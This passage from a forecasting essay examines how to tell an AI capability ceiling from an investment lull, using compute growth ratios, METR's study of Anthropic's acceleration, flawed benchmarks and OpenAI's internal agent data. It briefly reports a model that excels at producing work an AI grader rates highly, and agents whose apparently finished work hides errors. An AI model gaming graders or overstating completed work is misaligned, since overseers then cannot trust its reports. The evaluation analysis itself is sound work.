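Researchers can test this derivation without waiting for years of new models. A is constant within a family of models built by the same methods, so a log-log chart of the family's time horizon against training compute should be a straight line whose slope is the yield. Other families should have the same slope.

Whitfill and colleagues tried this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, but measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, allowing a different starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

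The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, as it would if a ceiling were approaching. But Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest model, with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), had no more text to learn from than the smallest, with 8 billion. Developers normally increase model size and training text together. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced an equally good model with size and data in balance. This raised the R² to 0.949, but some of the flattening remained.

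With a fitted yield of 0.454, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 10^0.454 = 2.8 times as long. The line covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it is based on only two families, both from 2024, before reasoning models were common. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive either.

They also tested how much the remaining flattening would matter. A curve whose yield declines as compute grows fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. With that curve, the time horizon reaches one working week seven years later under OpenAI's spending projections than it would if compute stayed on trend, compared with two years later if the yield is constant. Their forecast of 2033 for one-month tasks assumes a constant yield. More distant milestones slip further, since more of the progress towards them must happen after 2028, when compute growth slows. Slower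 compute growth therefore delays progress more if each step takes more compute than the last.

### Whether researchers matter as well

The main version of the derivation leaves out researchers, whether human or AI. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this is too pessimistic about labour. Economists' estimates of how well one input can replace another come from other industries, and he thinks labour can replace compute more easily in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this from data on AI labs, but two versions of its model give opposite answers. Labour and compute can replace each other in the first version, but each is of little use without the other in the second, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments.

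The dispute hardly affects the growth ratio when the researchers are human. Whitfill and colleagues add labour in an appendix, giving experiments a weight of about one third and researchers two thirds. OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. If compute growth halves and hiring continues as before, time-horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

Other weights give similar results. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher at Google DeepMind who guessed that ten times the compute would make work on its Gemini models about five times faster. That implies a weight of log 5 / log 10 = 0.70. The table assumes that compute had been quadrupling each year.

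| Weight of compute in algorithmic progress | Fall in growth of the time horizon when compute growth halves |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (compute only) | 50% |
| 0.70 | 47% |
| 0.45 | 44% |
| 0.33 | 43% |

AI that does research is a bigger problem for the ratio. Suppose it multiplies each researcher's output by ten within a year, so that with hiring the effective workforce grows 16-fold. If that growth continued, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by only about 25%, at a weight of 0.33, and the ratio would rise by half. This would still correctly indicate a slowdown in investment rather than a ceiling, because continued labour growth can only raise the ratio when compute slows.

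If AI makes researchers ten times as productive and then gets no better at helping them, the effective workforce goes back to growing as fast as the company hires, and the ratio falls back to its old level. Naam expects something like this in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, where he calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A fall from a high ratio to about 0.86 would fit his view, and it wouldn't show that methods had become any worse than they were in 2023.

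If a developer runs its AI research agents on the same compute as its experiments, a lull in investment reduces both the agents' labour and the experiments. Whitfill and colleagues point out that exact proportionality holds again whenever labour and compute grow at similar rates.

### The same test on an acceleration

METR has since run much the same test on a developer whose progress was speeding up. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares how fast capability grew before and after October 2025, then examines whether growth in inputs can explain the difference.

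METR measured capability with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, which also considered evidence it couldn't publish, judges that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Infobae notes that it might be too high because the index favours work that is easy to check and because growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The baseline also begins six months before the first reasoning model appeared. Epoch AI found that, across developers, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep, so some of Anthropic's acceleration may reflect an industry-wide change.

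METR had expected a smaller acceleration, since diminishing returns and the dependence on compute should make a large one difficult. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, because Anthropic's training compute was growing, but no faster than before. As 80,000 Hours explains, METR reasoned that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not have kept it going for a year. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

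AI would have to help a great deal to double the overall pace of progress. Suppose better software and more training compute each supply half of all progress. If compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace through labour alone takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra guesses that the figure is about tenfold by now, close to what Anthropic's staff say about themselves.

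Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to the idea that labour did this alone. A company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more compute to test their ideas. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

By this formula, tripling the pace takes 3^(1/0.55) = 7.4 times as much labour if compute stays on its old path. If compute rises along with labour, tripling both is enough. In July, METR (2026) guessed that research would go twice as fast once AI had sped up researchers about 3.5-fold, which fits the same formula (3.5^0.55 = 2.0).

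Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Splitting METR's 80% according to the exponents gives a similar figure for AI's share, 0.55 × 80% = 44%. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also argue that growing inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because most research compute goes to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

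Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check of whether inputs explain all of the faster progress. If they did, research compute would also have had to grow 1.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, which means about fourteenfold a year instead of fourfold. The company's spending on research compute grew about fivefold in the year to mid-2026, only 1.16 times as fast on that scale. Growth then picked up. Its total compute bill nearly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, an annual rate of over eightfold, or 1.56 times as fast.

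Dividing 1.9 by these two numbers suggests that Anthropic's growth ratio rose by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.6. The higher figure is probably more accurate, because much of the compute bought in the third quarter came too late for the models METR studied. Tadepalli is right that METR's headline leaves out research compute, which therefore explains part of the acceleration, but probably not all of it. The ratio falls below its old level only if we combine the lowest growth METR considers likely, 1.3, with the fastest growth of compute, and even then it falls by 17%, far less than a halving.

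The effect of a cut in research compute depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI and how much from compute. If Tadepalli is right, the cut would undo much of the acceleration. If METR is right, more of it would survive for as long as the AI kept getting more useful.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's side of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasons for the 80% figure. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make the work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have shown other developers how to go faster.

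Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind either complained that the evidence was thin or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its capabilities. invertedpassion (2026) adds in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that a company about to list its shares gains from appearing to accelerate. This incentive is a reason for caution about the AECI scores, which Anthropic produced. It is a weaker objection to METR's conclusions, because METR also saw the underlying data on training and algorithms and conducted about 15 interviews with key staff, by Mowshowitz's count.

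### How a deep lull can hide a ceiling

The growth ratio works best while compute is growing fast. With a scatter of half a doubling, a forecaster needs a gap of about 1.4 doublings, as in the test across generations. If the ratio halves from 0.86 to 0.43, the time horizon falls another 0.43 doublings behind its earlier trend each time research compute doubles. The gap reaches 1.4 doublings after 1.4 / 0.43 = 3.3 doublings of compute.

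| Yearly growth of research compute | Time needed to detect a halved ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Fourfold | 20 months |
| Twofold | 3.3 years |
| 40% | 6.7 years |
| 10% | 24 years |

If compute stops growing, the ratio of progress to compute growth is undefined. Current methods could then reach their limit without anyone noticing, because nobody would be trying them at a larger scale. Forecasters would reasonably attribute the slow progress to the slowdown in investment and expect a recovery when funding returned, so they would discover the ceiling only after developers had spent the new money.

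The most direct way to keep measuring the returns to compute during a slowdown in investment is to test model families that come in several sizes. The 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 differ about fiftyfold in training compute, or 5.7 doublings, which is more variation than the industry produces in two years of fast growth. A forecaster could estimate how much capability improves with each doubling of compute within each new family, and watch whether that gain shrinks from one family to the next, especially among the largest models. This method measures only the returns to larger training runs, so it would miss a slowdown in new ideas. It is also unreliable if a developer trains its small models on the outputs of its large ones, because the small models then benefit from compute that isn't counted as theirs.

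A lull in investment rarely affects all developers equally, so comparing their progress can help show whether there is also a ceiling. When one developer keeps quadrupling its research compute while its rivals' compute stays flat, its models should stay on trend if the lull is the only problem. If there is also a ceiling, they should slow down along with everyone else's. Comparing developers at a single date is less useful. With a yield of 0.454, four times the training compute makes the time horizon only 1.9 times as long, which is hard to distinguish from the scatter. Smaller developers also copy methods from larger ones, which makes compute look less valuable than it is.

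A third approach holds training compute fixed and measures how much the best model at that level improves each year. This isolates algorithmic progress, which comparisons within one family of models can't measure. Whitfill and colleagues use the Llama and Qwen slope and METR's data to estimate that the algorithmic factor has grown about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. At 3.5-fold a year, the time horizon at a fixed level of compute should double about every 15 months. If doubling took three years while developers were still running plenty of experiments, they would probably be running out of ideas.

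The comparison has to be made at a level of compute close to that of the largest current runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that saves only 10% at a small scale but makes training four times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. A comparison at the small scale would miss nearly all of the gain. Davidson thinks AI companies avoid most of this error because they probably measure their progress every few months, at whatever scale they have reached. He wants them to publish the results. Outsiders so far have only some of the data they need. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, which would help with the denominator of the ratio if other developers published similar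 figures.

### Running out of training data

A shortage of training data would look like a ceiling in the growth ratio, because each increase in compute would add less capability even if developers kept buying chips.

Whitfill and colleagues' adjustment for Llama shows why. It treats a model's avoidable error as the sum of two parts, one that shrinks as the model gets larger and one that shrinks as it trains on more data. Suppose each part starts at 10 units, and the first part halves each time the model gets ten times larger. If the data stay the same, the total falls from 20 to 15, then 12.5, then 11.25. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and brings half the gain, and the error never falls below 10, however much compute is used.

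This also suggests how to recognise a data shortage. If a model family's performance flattens at the top, and adjusting for the balance between model size and training data removes the flattening, then the models were short of data and more would help. If the flattening remains, something else is limiting them. For Llama and Qwen, the adjustment removed part of the flattening.

Good text on the internet is limited, and developers have responded partly by paying for new data. invertedpassion describes an industry, now worth about $10 billion, that builds practice environments for reinforcement learning. A supplier hires an expert in, say, cross-border company buyouts to design a realistic task, the documents an agent would need and the criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these environments. METR saw no sign that a lack of data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months,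 but it isn't confident of this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

People now make much of the data to order, so a data shortage can also come from a lack of money. If a developer protected its compute budget but cut spending on practice environments, its growth ratio would fall even though its methods still worked. The ratio counts only compute, so the forecaster has to check whether spending on data has kept up before blaming a ceiling. Developers have hit a ceiling, in the form of rising costs, if they are paying more for data every year and getting less capability from it.

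### A rule for reading the ratio

A forecaster should calculate the growth ratio over a period in which research compute has doubled at least three times, comparing each model with the compute available about three months before its release. A ratio that stays at or above 0.86 is evidence against a ceiling, even if progress per year looks slow. A ratio below 0.43 is strong evidence for a ceiling if the split of compute between training and experiments has not changed much and developers have not cut their spending on data.

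If the ratio is between 0.43 and 0.86, the forecaster should look for a second measurement before deciding. Among models without reasoning, the top ECI score rose by about 3 points per doubling of compute. A drop from 7 points per doubling to 3 could therefore be the end of a one-off boost, but a drop below 1.5 would be hard to explain that way. If compute has doubled fewer than three times because of a lull, the ratio isn't enough to decide, and the slope within new model families becomes the best evidence.

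## Checking for stalls below human level

When the growth ratio is unclear, a forecaster can look at tasks that people do well and models do badly. The 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, lists several. The best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, R&D World reports. On PaperArena, a set of questions about scientific papers, the best system scored 38.8% and human experts scored 83.5%. On ReplicationBench, where AI agents try to reproduce published astrophysics results, the best systems scored below 20%, according to the index. If such gaps persist while developers use far more compute, they are evidence of a capability ceiling.

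### The argument from human level

Models can stop improving at a task because no better score is possible. For example, nobody can predict coin tosses correctly more than half the time or get full marks on a test with a wrong answer key. If people score higher than the model on the same task, this can't be why it stalled. If people read 90% of a set of clocks correctly, at least 90% of the clocks are readable, so a model stuck at 50% must be falling short for another reason.

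If research compute has kept growing, lack of money is also a poor explanation for the stall. If the same developers' models have kept improving at other tasks, the developers evidently still know how to turn compute into capability. The most likely remaining explanation is that current methods don't suit this task.

The argument doesn't work above human level. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 of Paul Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave AI systems a budget of $300 for each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. If the best score is still 3% in 2028, the reason may be the difficulty of the problems, since no human had solved them either.

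Even when a model scores below human level, its developers may simply not have trained it for the task. In September 2025 Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a test with 180 clock faces, and the best model read 13.3% of them correctly, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports a top score of 66.7% a year later. Illingworth argues that the gap shrank once somebody had turned it into a benchmark, because clocks have right answers and anyone can produce endless labelled examples. The low score in 2025 probably reflected developers' priorities more than the limits of their methods.

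Training on a task can also produce gains that don't fully carry over to variations of it. IEEE Spectrum (2025) describes an experiment in which extra training improved clock reading, but performance dropped again on new clock images. If developers have to pay for each skill separately, and again for each variation, rising costs act as a ceiling even though no score stays flat.

A stall in one skill doesn't necessarily hold back the rest. A version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, when the best models still misread most analog clocks. A stall in finding the right button on a screen would matter much more to anyone who expects AI to do office work, because many jobs depend on that skill and few depend on reading a dial.

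### Setting up the test

These objections affect which tasks to choose and how long to wait. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Choose about ten tasks in advance, each with a human baseline from the same questions and the same grading. Prefer skills that much other work needs and that developers are trying to improve.
2. Record the best score from any developer in each model generation, with whatever settings and tools work best.
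3. Call a task stalled if that score has not risen by more than the measurement error over three generations, or about 18 months, while research compute at the leading developers has grown at least eightfold.
4. Have people inspect the failures, to make sure that the models really failed.
5. Treat the result as evidence for a ceiling if at least three of the ten tasks have stalled.

Eightfold growth is three doublings, which take 18 months at the recent pace. The growth ratio has the same requirement. If each task had an independent 5% chance of a false stall, the fifth step would give a false alarm about 1% of the time.

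The measurement error depends on the size of the test. With n questions and a score near p, a gain has to exceed roughly

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

to stand out from chance at the 95% level. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PaperArena*, used 784 questions. Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ReplicationBench*, used 111 tasks from 20 papers and estimated an error of about 3 points in each score, which we can use directly.

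| Test | Size | Score in the AI Index | Gain that stands out from error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClockBench | 180 clocks | 50.1% | 10 points |
| PaperArena | 784 questions | 38.8% | 5 points |
| ReplicationBench | 111 tasks | below 20% | 8 points |

All three tests are large enough for this purpose. If the odds of a correct answer rise 2.7-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration, a score of 20% should reach 53% in 18 months.

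### How a stall can be false

Faulty grading made progress appear to stall on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. When OpenAI investigated, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of them, the tests rejected correct solutions over details that didn't matter. For example, one task required a function called get_annotation, but its description never mentioned that name. Another 18.8% tested for features that were not in the task description.

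There are about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the real maximum was about 84%, which is three points above the top score and below the 88% that forecasters had expected by the end of 2025. A proper human baseline would have exposed the problem, because engineers working under the same rules would have failed the same tasks.

Leaked answers can hide a real stall. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included a detail that was in the software's release notes but not in the task.

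OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Yet the top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models can score above 70% because some of the faulty tests let incomplete solutions pass.

Human baselines need the same scrutiny. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games without instructions, has an unusually careful one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public, who received about $130 per session plus $5 for each game they solved. They had the same information as the models and could try each game only once. ARC Prize calls the games 100% solvable by humans because at least two people beat each one. But across the 25 games with published results,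 players won only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. A model that won 60% of the games would be below human level by the first standard and well above it by the second. The forecaster therefore has to decide beforehand whether to compare models with an average person, a typical expert or the best of a group.

The other human baselines are weaker. ClockBench's came from five people. PaperArena's came from three PhD candidates who answered 200 of the questions using Google and GPT-4o, so the 83.5% is a score for people working with AI. Groups this small can show that a task is possible, but not whether the human level is 80% or 90%. Volunteers with no reason to try hard would make the baseline too low, and a stalled model could then seem to have reached human level.

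People and models sometimes do different tasks on the same benchmark. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) tests whether models can locate elements on a screen. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 31% to 32%, while people scored 96.9%. But the people chose between two candidates, so guessing would have given them 50%, while the models had to name a point inside the right box, which is very hard to do by luck.

Poor software around a model can also hold its score down. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Part of the reason was a scoring rule that squares inefficiency, so a model that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. ARC Prize's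 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests raised the score to 99.9%. At the low reasoning setting, the same change raised it from 17.5% to 98.0%. With the better software and maximum reasoning, the model needed fewer moves than the median player on 96% of levels.

CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce a paper's results from its code, ended in much the same way. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard records that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better after an outside researcher replaced the software around it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so its earlier score had understated what the model could already do. The benchmark's organisers also corrected a few grading errors, then declared it solved.

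### Which of the gaps have closed

AI models have quickly narrowed the gap with humans at reading analogue clocks, but they still trailed in September 2026. Agarwal (2026), in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*, identifies the model in the AI Index as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High. An earlier leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, provides another data point.

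| When | Best ClockBench score | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | 13.3% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Around the turn of the year | 39.4% | Qwen3-VL |
| April 2026 | 50.1% | GPT-5.4 High |
| September 2026 | 66.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol Max |

The gap between the best model and the human baseline shrank from 76 points to 24 in a year, while the baseline rose only from 89.1% to 90.7%. Between April and September, the best model's odds of reading a clock correctly doubled from about even to 2 to 1. At that pace, it would match people's odds of nearly 10 to 1 around September 2027. If the top score is still below about 76% in March 2028, after an eightfold increase in compute, progress on clock reading will have stalled.

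The intermediate leaderboard also shows why the forecaster should record the best result at any setting. Qwen3-VL scored 39.4% in its ordinary version but 14.4% in its reasoning version, and GPT-5 scored 32.8% and 11.1% respectively. Testing only the reasoning versions would have put both models close to the original 13.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 13.3% to 18.9% between the two leaderboards with no change of model, so a five-point gain between generations means little here.

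Scores differ on other clock tests. In *State Beyond Appearance* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro read 22% of clocks to within one minute and 41% to within five. Widening the tolerance nearly doubled the score, so it has to stay fixed across a series. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, used newer models to read clocks in 1,799 AI-generated images, and reports agreement on 96.0% and 97.3% of the dials. This suggests that recent models can read plain clocks, though two models can agree on a wrong reading, and many of the clocks showed 10:10.

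PaperArena's 38.8% can't show a stall, because it comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that was several generations old by the end of 2026. The limited comparison available between older and newer models shows improvement. With several agents working together, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 29.3% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 36.7%, a gain of about seven points, which is larger than the error.

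ReplicationBench looks more like a stall. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored 19%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22%, which is slightly above the figure in the AI Index but still a gain within the error. However, the three models came out within about seven months, and at the usual pace research compute would have grown only about 2.2-fold in that time. The best results over repeated attempts also rose, from 33% to 36% to 39%, which suggests that the models could do more than they did reliably.

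Ye and colleagues ran the models with simple supporting software, and most agents stopped early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically used 40 minutes and about 30,000 tokens of the six hours and 5 million tokens it was allowed. The test also has no measured human baseline, so nobody knows what a human expert would score in six hours. The tasks are possible, since the original astronomers obtained the results, but experts estimated that the four hardest would take a person several weeks.

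Two other weaknesses worth tracking are locating things on a screen and controlling robots' hands. On the human-checked questions in *GUI-Primitives*, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 24.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 25.0%, which hints that scale doesn't help much with the first task. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that in November 2026 nine leading models each controlled a simulated humanoid. None put any laundry into a washing machine, and together they got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 trials. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, better control software alone raised GPT-6 Astra's successes from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, so the models may not be the main obstacle. Neither weakness yet has a long enough series of scores to show a stall.

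### FrontierMath, a limit that disappeared

FrontierMath shows that a low score can be very misleading. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In December 2024 most models solved about 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. OpenAI reported more than 25% for o3, but Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured about 10% for the version released in April 2025. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the models of the day could solve less than 70% of the problems, according to its page *AI in math*. By September 2026 the top score was 94%, according to Todd.

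Some of the apparent limit came from errors in the benchmark. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A perfect mathematician would therefore have scored only about two thirds, close to the limit estimated the previous October. A LessWrong post, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, had already pointed out a nonsensical formula in the first public sample problem, and the problem's author confirmed it.

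Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of problems. According to Digital Applied (2026), all scores rose after the correction, but the ranking of the models stayed similar. A forecaster who combined old and new scores in one trend would therefore overstate progress.

We can estimate how much the errors lowered scores on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro set a record by solving 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Epoch AI later corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed 7, which left about 30 of the 48 unaffected. If all 15 problems the model solved were among those 30, it scored about 50% on them. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude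 Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. So the correction could explain a rise from 31% to about 50%, but most of the remaining 38 points must be real progress. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, but that can't explain a high score by an Anthropic model.

### Whether imitation stops at human level

Language models learn first from text that people wrote, so we might expect their performance to level off near that of the people they imitate. Such a plateau would be a ceiling on one training method, and it wouldn't explain why a model is stuck at half the human score.

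A model trained only to imitate people can still do better than the people who supplied the examples. If five people each read a clock correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 99% of the time. A model that learned the most common answer would be more accurate than any of them. The advantage disappears when people share the same misconception, and a majority vote can't produce an idea that nobody has had.

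Reinforcement learning removes the need for human examples where a computer can check the answers, and in mathematics human level was evidently no barrier. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* traces the results. About five years ago, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a set of basic problems, compared with 60% for children aged 9 to 12. By autumn 2026, an internal OpenAI model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the company then tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and published 722 manuscripts.

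These results don't show what happens when only people can judge the work. If human approval is the only training signal, a model may learn only what its judges can recognise as better. Such a limit would be hard to spot. On MMMU, a test with diagrams, charts and equations, the best models in the AI Index were within 0.4 points of the best human experts. If they stay there, the cause could equally be imitation of people, saturation of the test or a few wrong answers in the key. To tell which, a forecaster would need harder tasks of the same kind, on which experts still agree about what makes an answer better.

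## Looking for results where feedback is fast

Test scores can also hide a ceiling, because they can keep rising after models stop becoming more useful. Developers may train on tasks that resemble the tests, and the tests may leave out whatever makes real work hard. The growth ratio would still look healthy, since the time horizon and the ECI both come from tests. To detect this, a forecaster can look for results, meaning finished work that somebody wanted for its own sake.

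Results should appear soonest in fast-feedback domains, and four of these stand out:

| Domain | What counts as a result | How people check it | Where work can still pile up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | A change that goes into use | They run tests, then review the code | Review |
| AI research | A method that improves the next model | They run an experiment | Compute for experiments |
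| Mathematics | A proof of an open problem | A computer or another mathematician checks the steps | Explaining the proof |
| Software security | A flaw that an attacker could use | They reproduce the attack | Repairs |

Nobody in these domains has to wait for a factory, a regulator or a clinical trial, so better models should bring better results within months. If test scores rise for a year but results don't improve, which we can call a failure to convert, the scores probably overstate capability.

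Most of the economy gives feedback too slowly for this test. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit unchanged at 37%. The survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that 95% of pilots were failing. A ceiling could explain these figures, but so could companies still learning to use the tools. If weak profits have a probability of 0.8 under a ceiling and 0.7 under a funding lull, the likelihood ratio is 1.14, and a forecaster who starts at 20% for a ceiling moves only to 22%.

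### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

The most detailed public record of real work comes from OpenAI, whose researchers hand tasks to AI agents throughout the day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report of November 2026 estimates how often the agents complete these tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase in the odds of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
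| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold |

Over these seven months, the odds of success rose faster than in the earlier illustration of steady progress, where they rose 2.7-fold in a year.

For its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and included only tasks where the classifier could find evidence of the real outcome. OpenAI left out uncertain cases and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The November figures count only successes without intervention and use an updated method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so a forecaster shouldn't treat the two sets of figures as one series.

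OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 72% on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones. If easy tasks grow from 21% to 58% of the total, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the models. That would be a very large shift in seven months. The September report also describes researchers delegating longer and more high-level work, which could just as well have held the success rate down.

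The mix matters because success varies so much between kinds of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, adds two rates to those that OpenAI highlights:

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
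| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

If OpenAI recalculated the March and October figures with the same mix of tasks, we would know how much of the rise came from better models.

An AI judge is another possible source of error. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. Most user feedback was negative, despite high test scores. The model also seems very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. A success rate based on an AI classifier could rise for the same reason, so people should check a sample of the judgements by hand.

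Some of OpenAI's evidence doesn't depend on a grader. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests have gone instead. Attendance at several teams' troubleshooting office hours fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. People evidently now go to the agents for answers they used to get from colleagues.

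Figures on how much researchers use the agents are weaker evidence. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October, an elevenfold increase, but The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that running time is a poor measure of output quality. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 30% of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months. That is a lot for a research team to give up, but the choice was hypothetical. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

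Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work led by its model Claude. That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the 26% figure, so the figure has the same weakness as an AI classifier.

### Naam's case against the benchmark charts

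Ramez Naam, whose doubts about self-improving AI were discussed earlier, thinks that data like OpenAI's discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. On METR's chart, the 80% time horizon grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. For newer models, forecasters often estimate the time horizon from ECI scores, counting five points as one doubling. Some extend these trends to forecast that by 2027 AI will do tasks that take people years.

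Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares the estimates with the companies' own records. At Google, models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes. At OpenAI, the equivalent is about 16 minutes. The benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, or roughly six and nine hours. Naam had already raised the 16-minute figure to allow for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that models can complete by more than a hundredfold.

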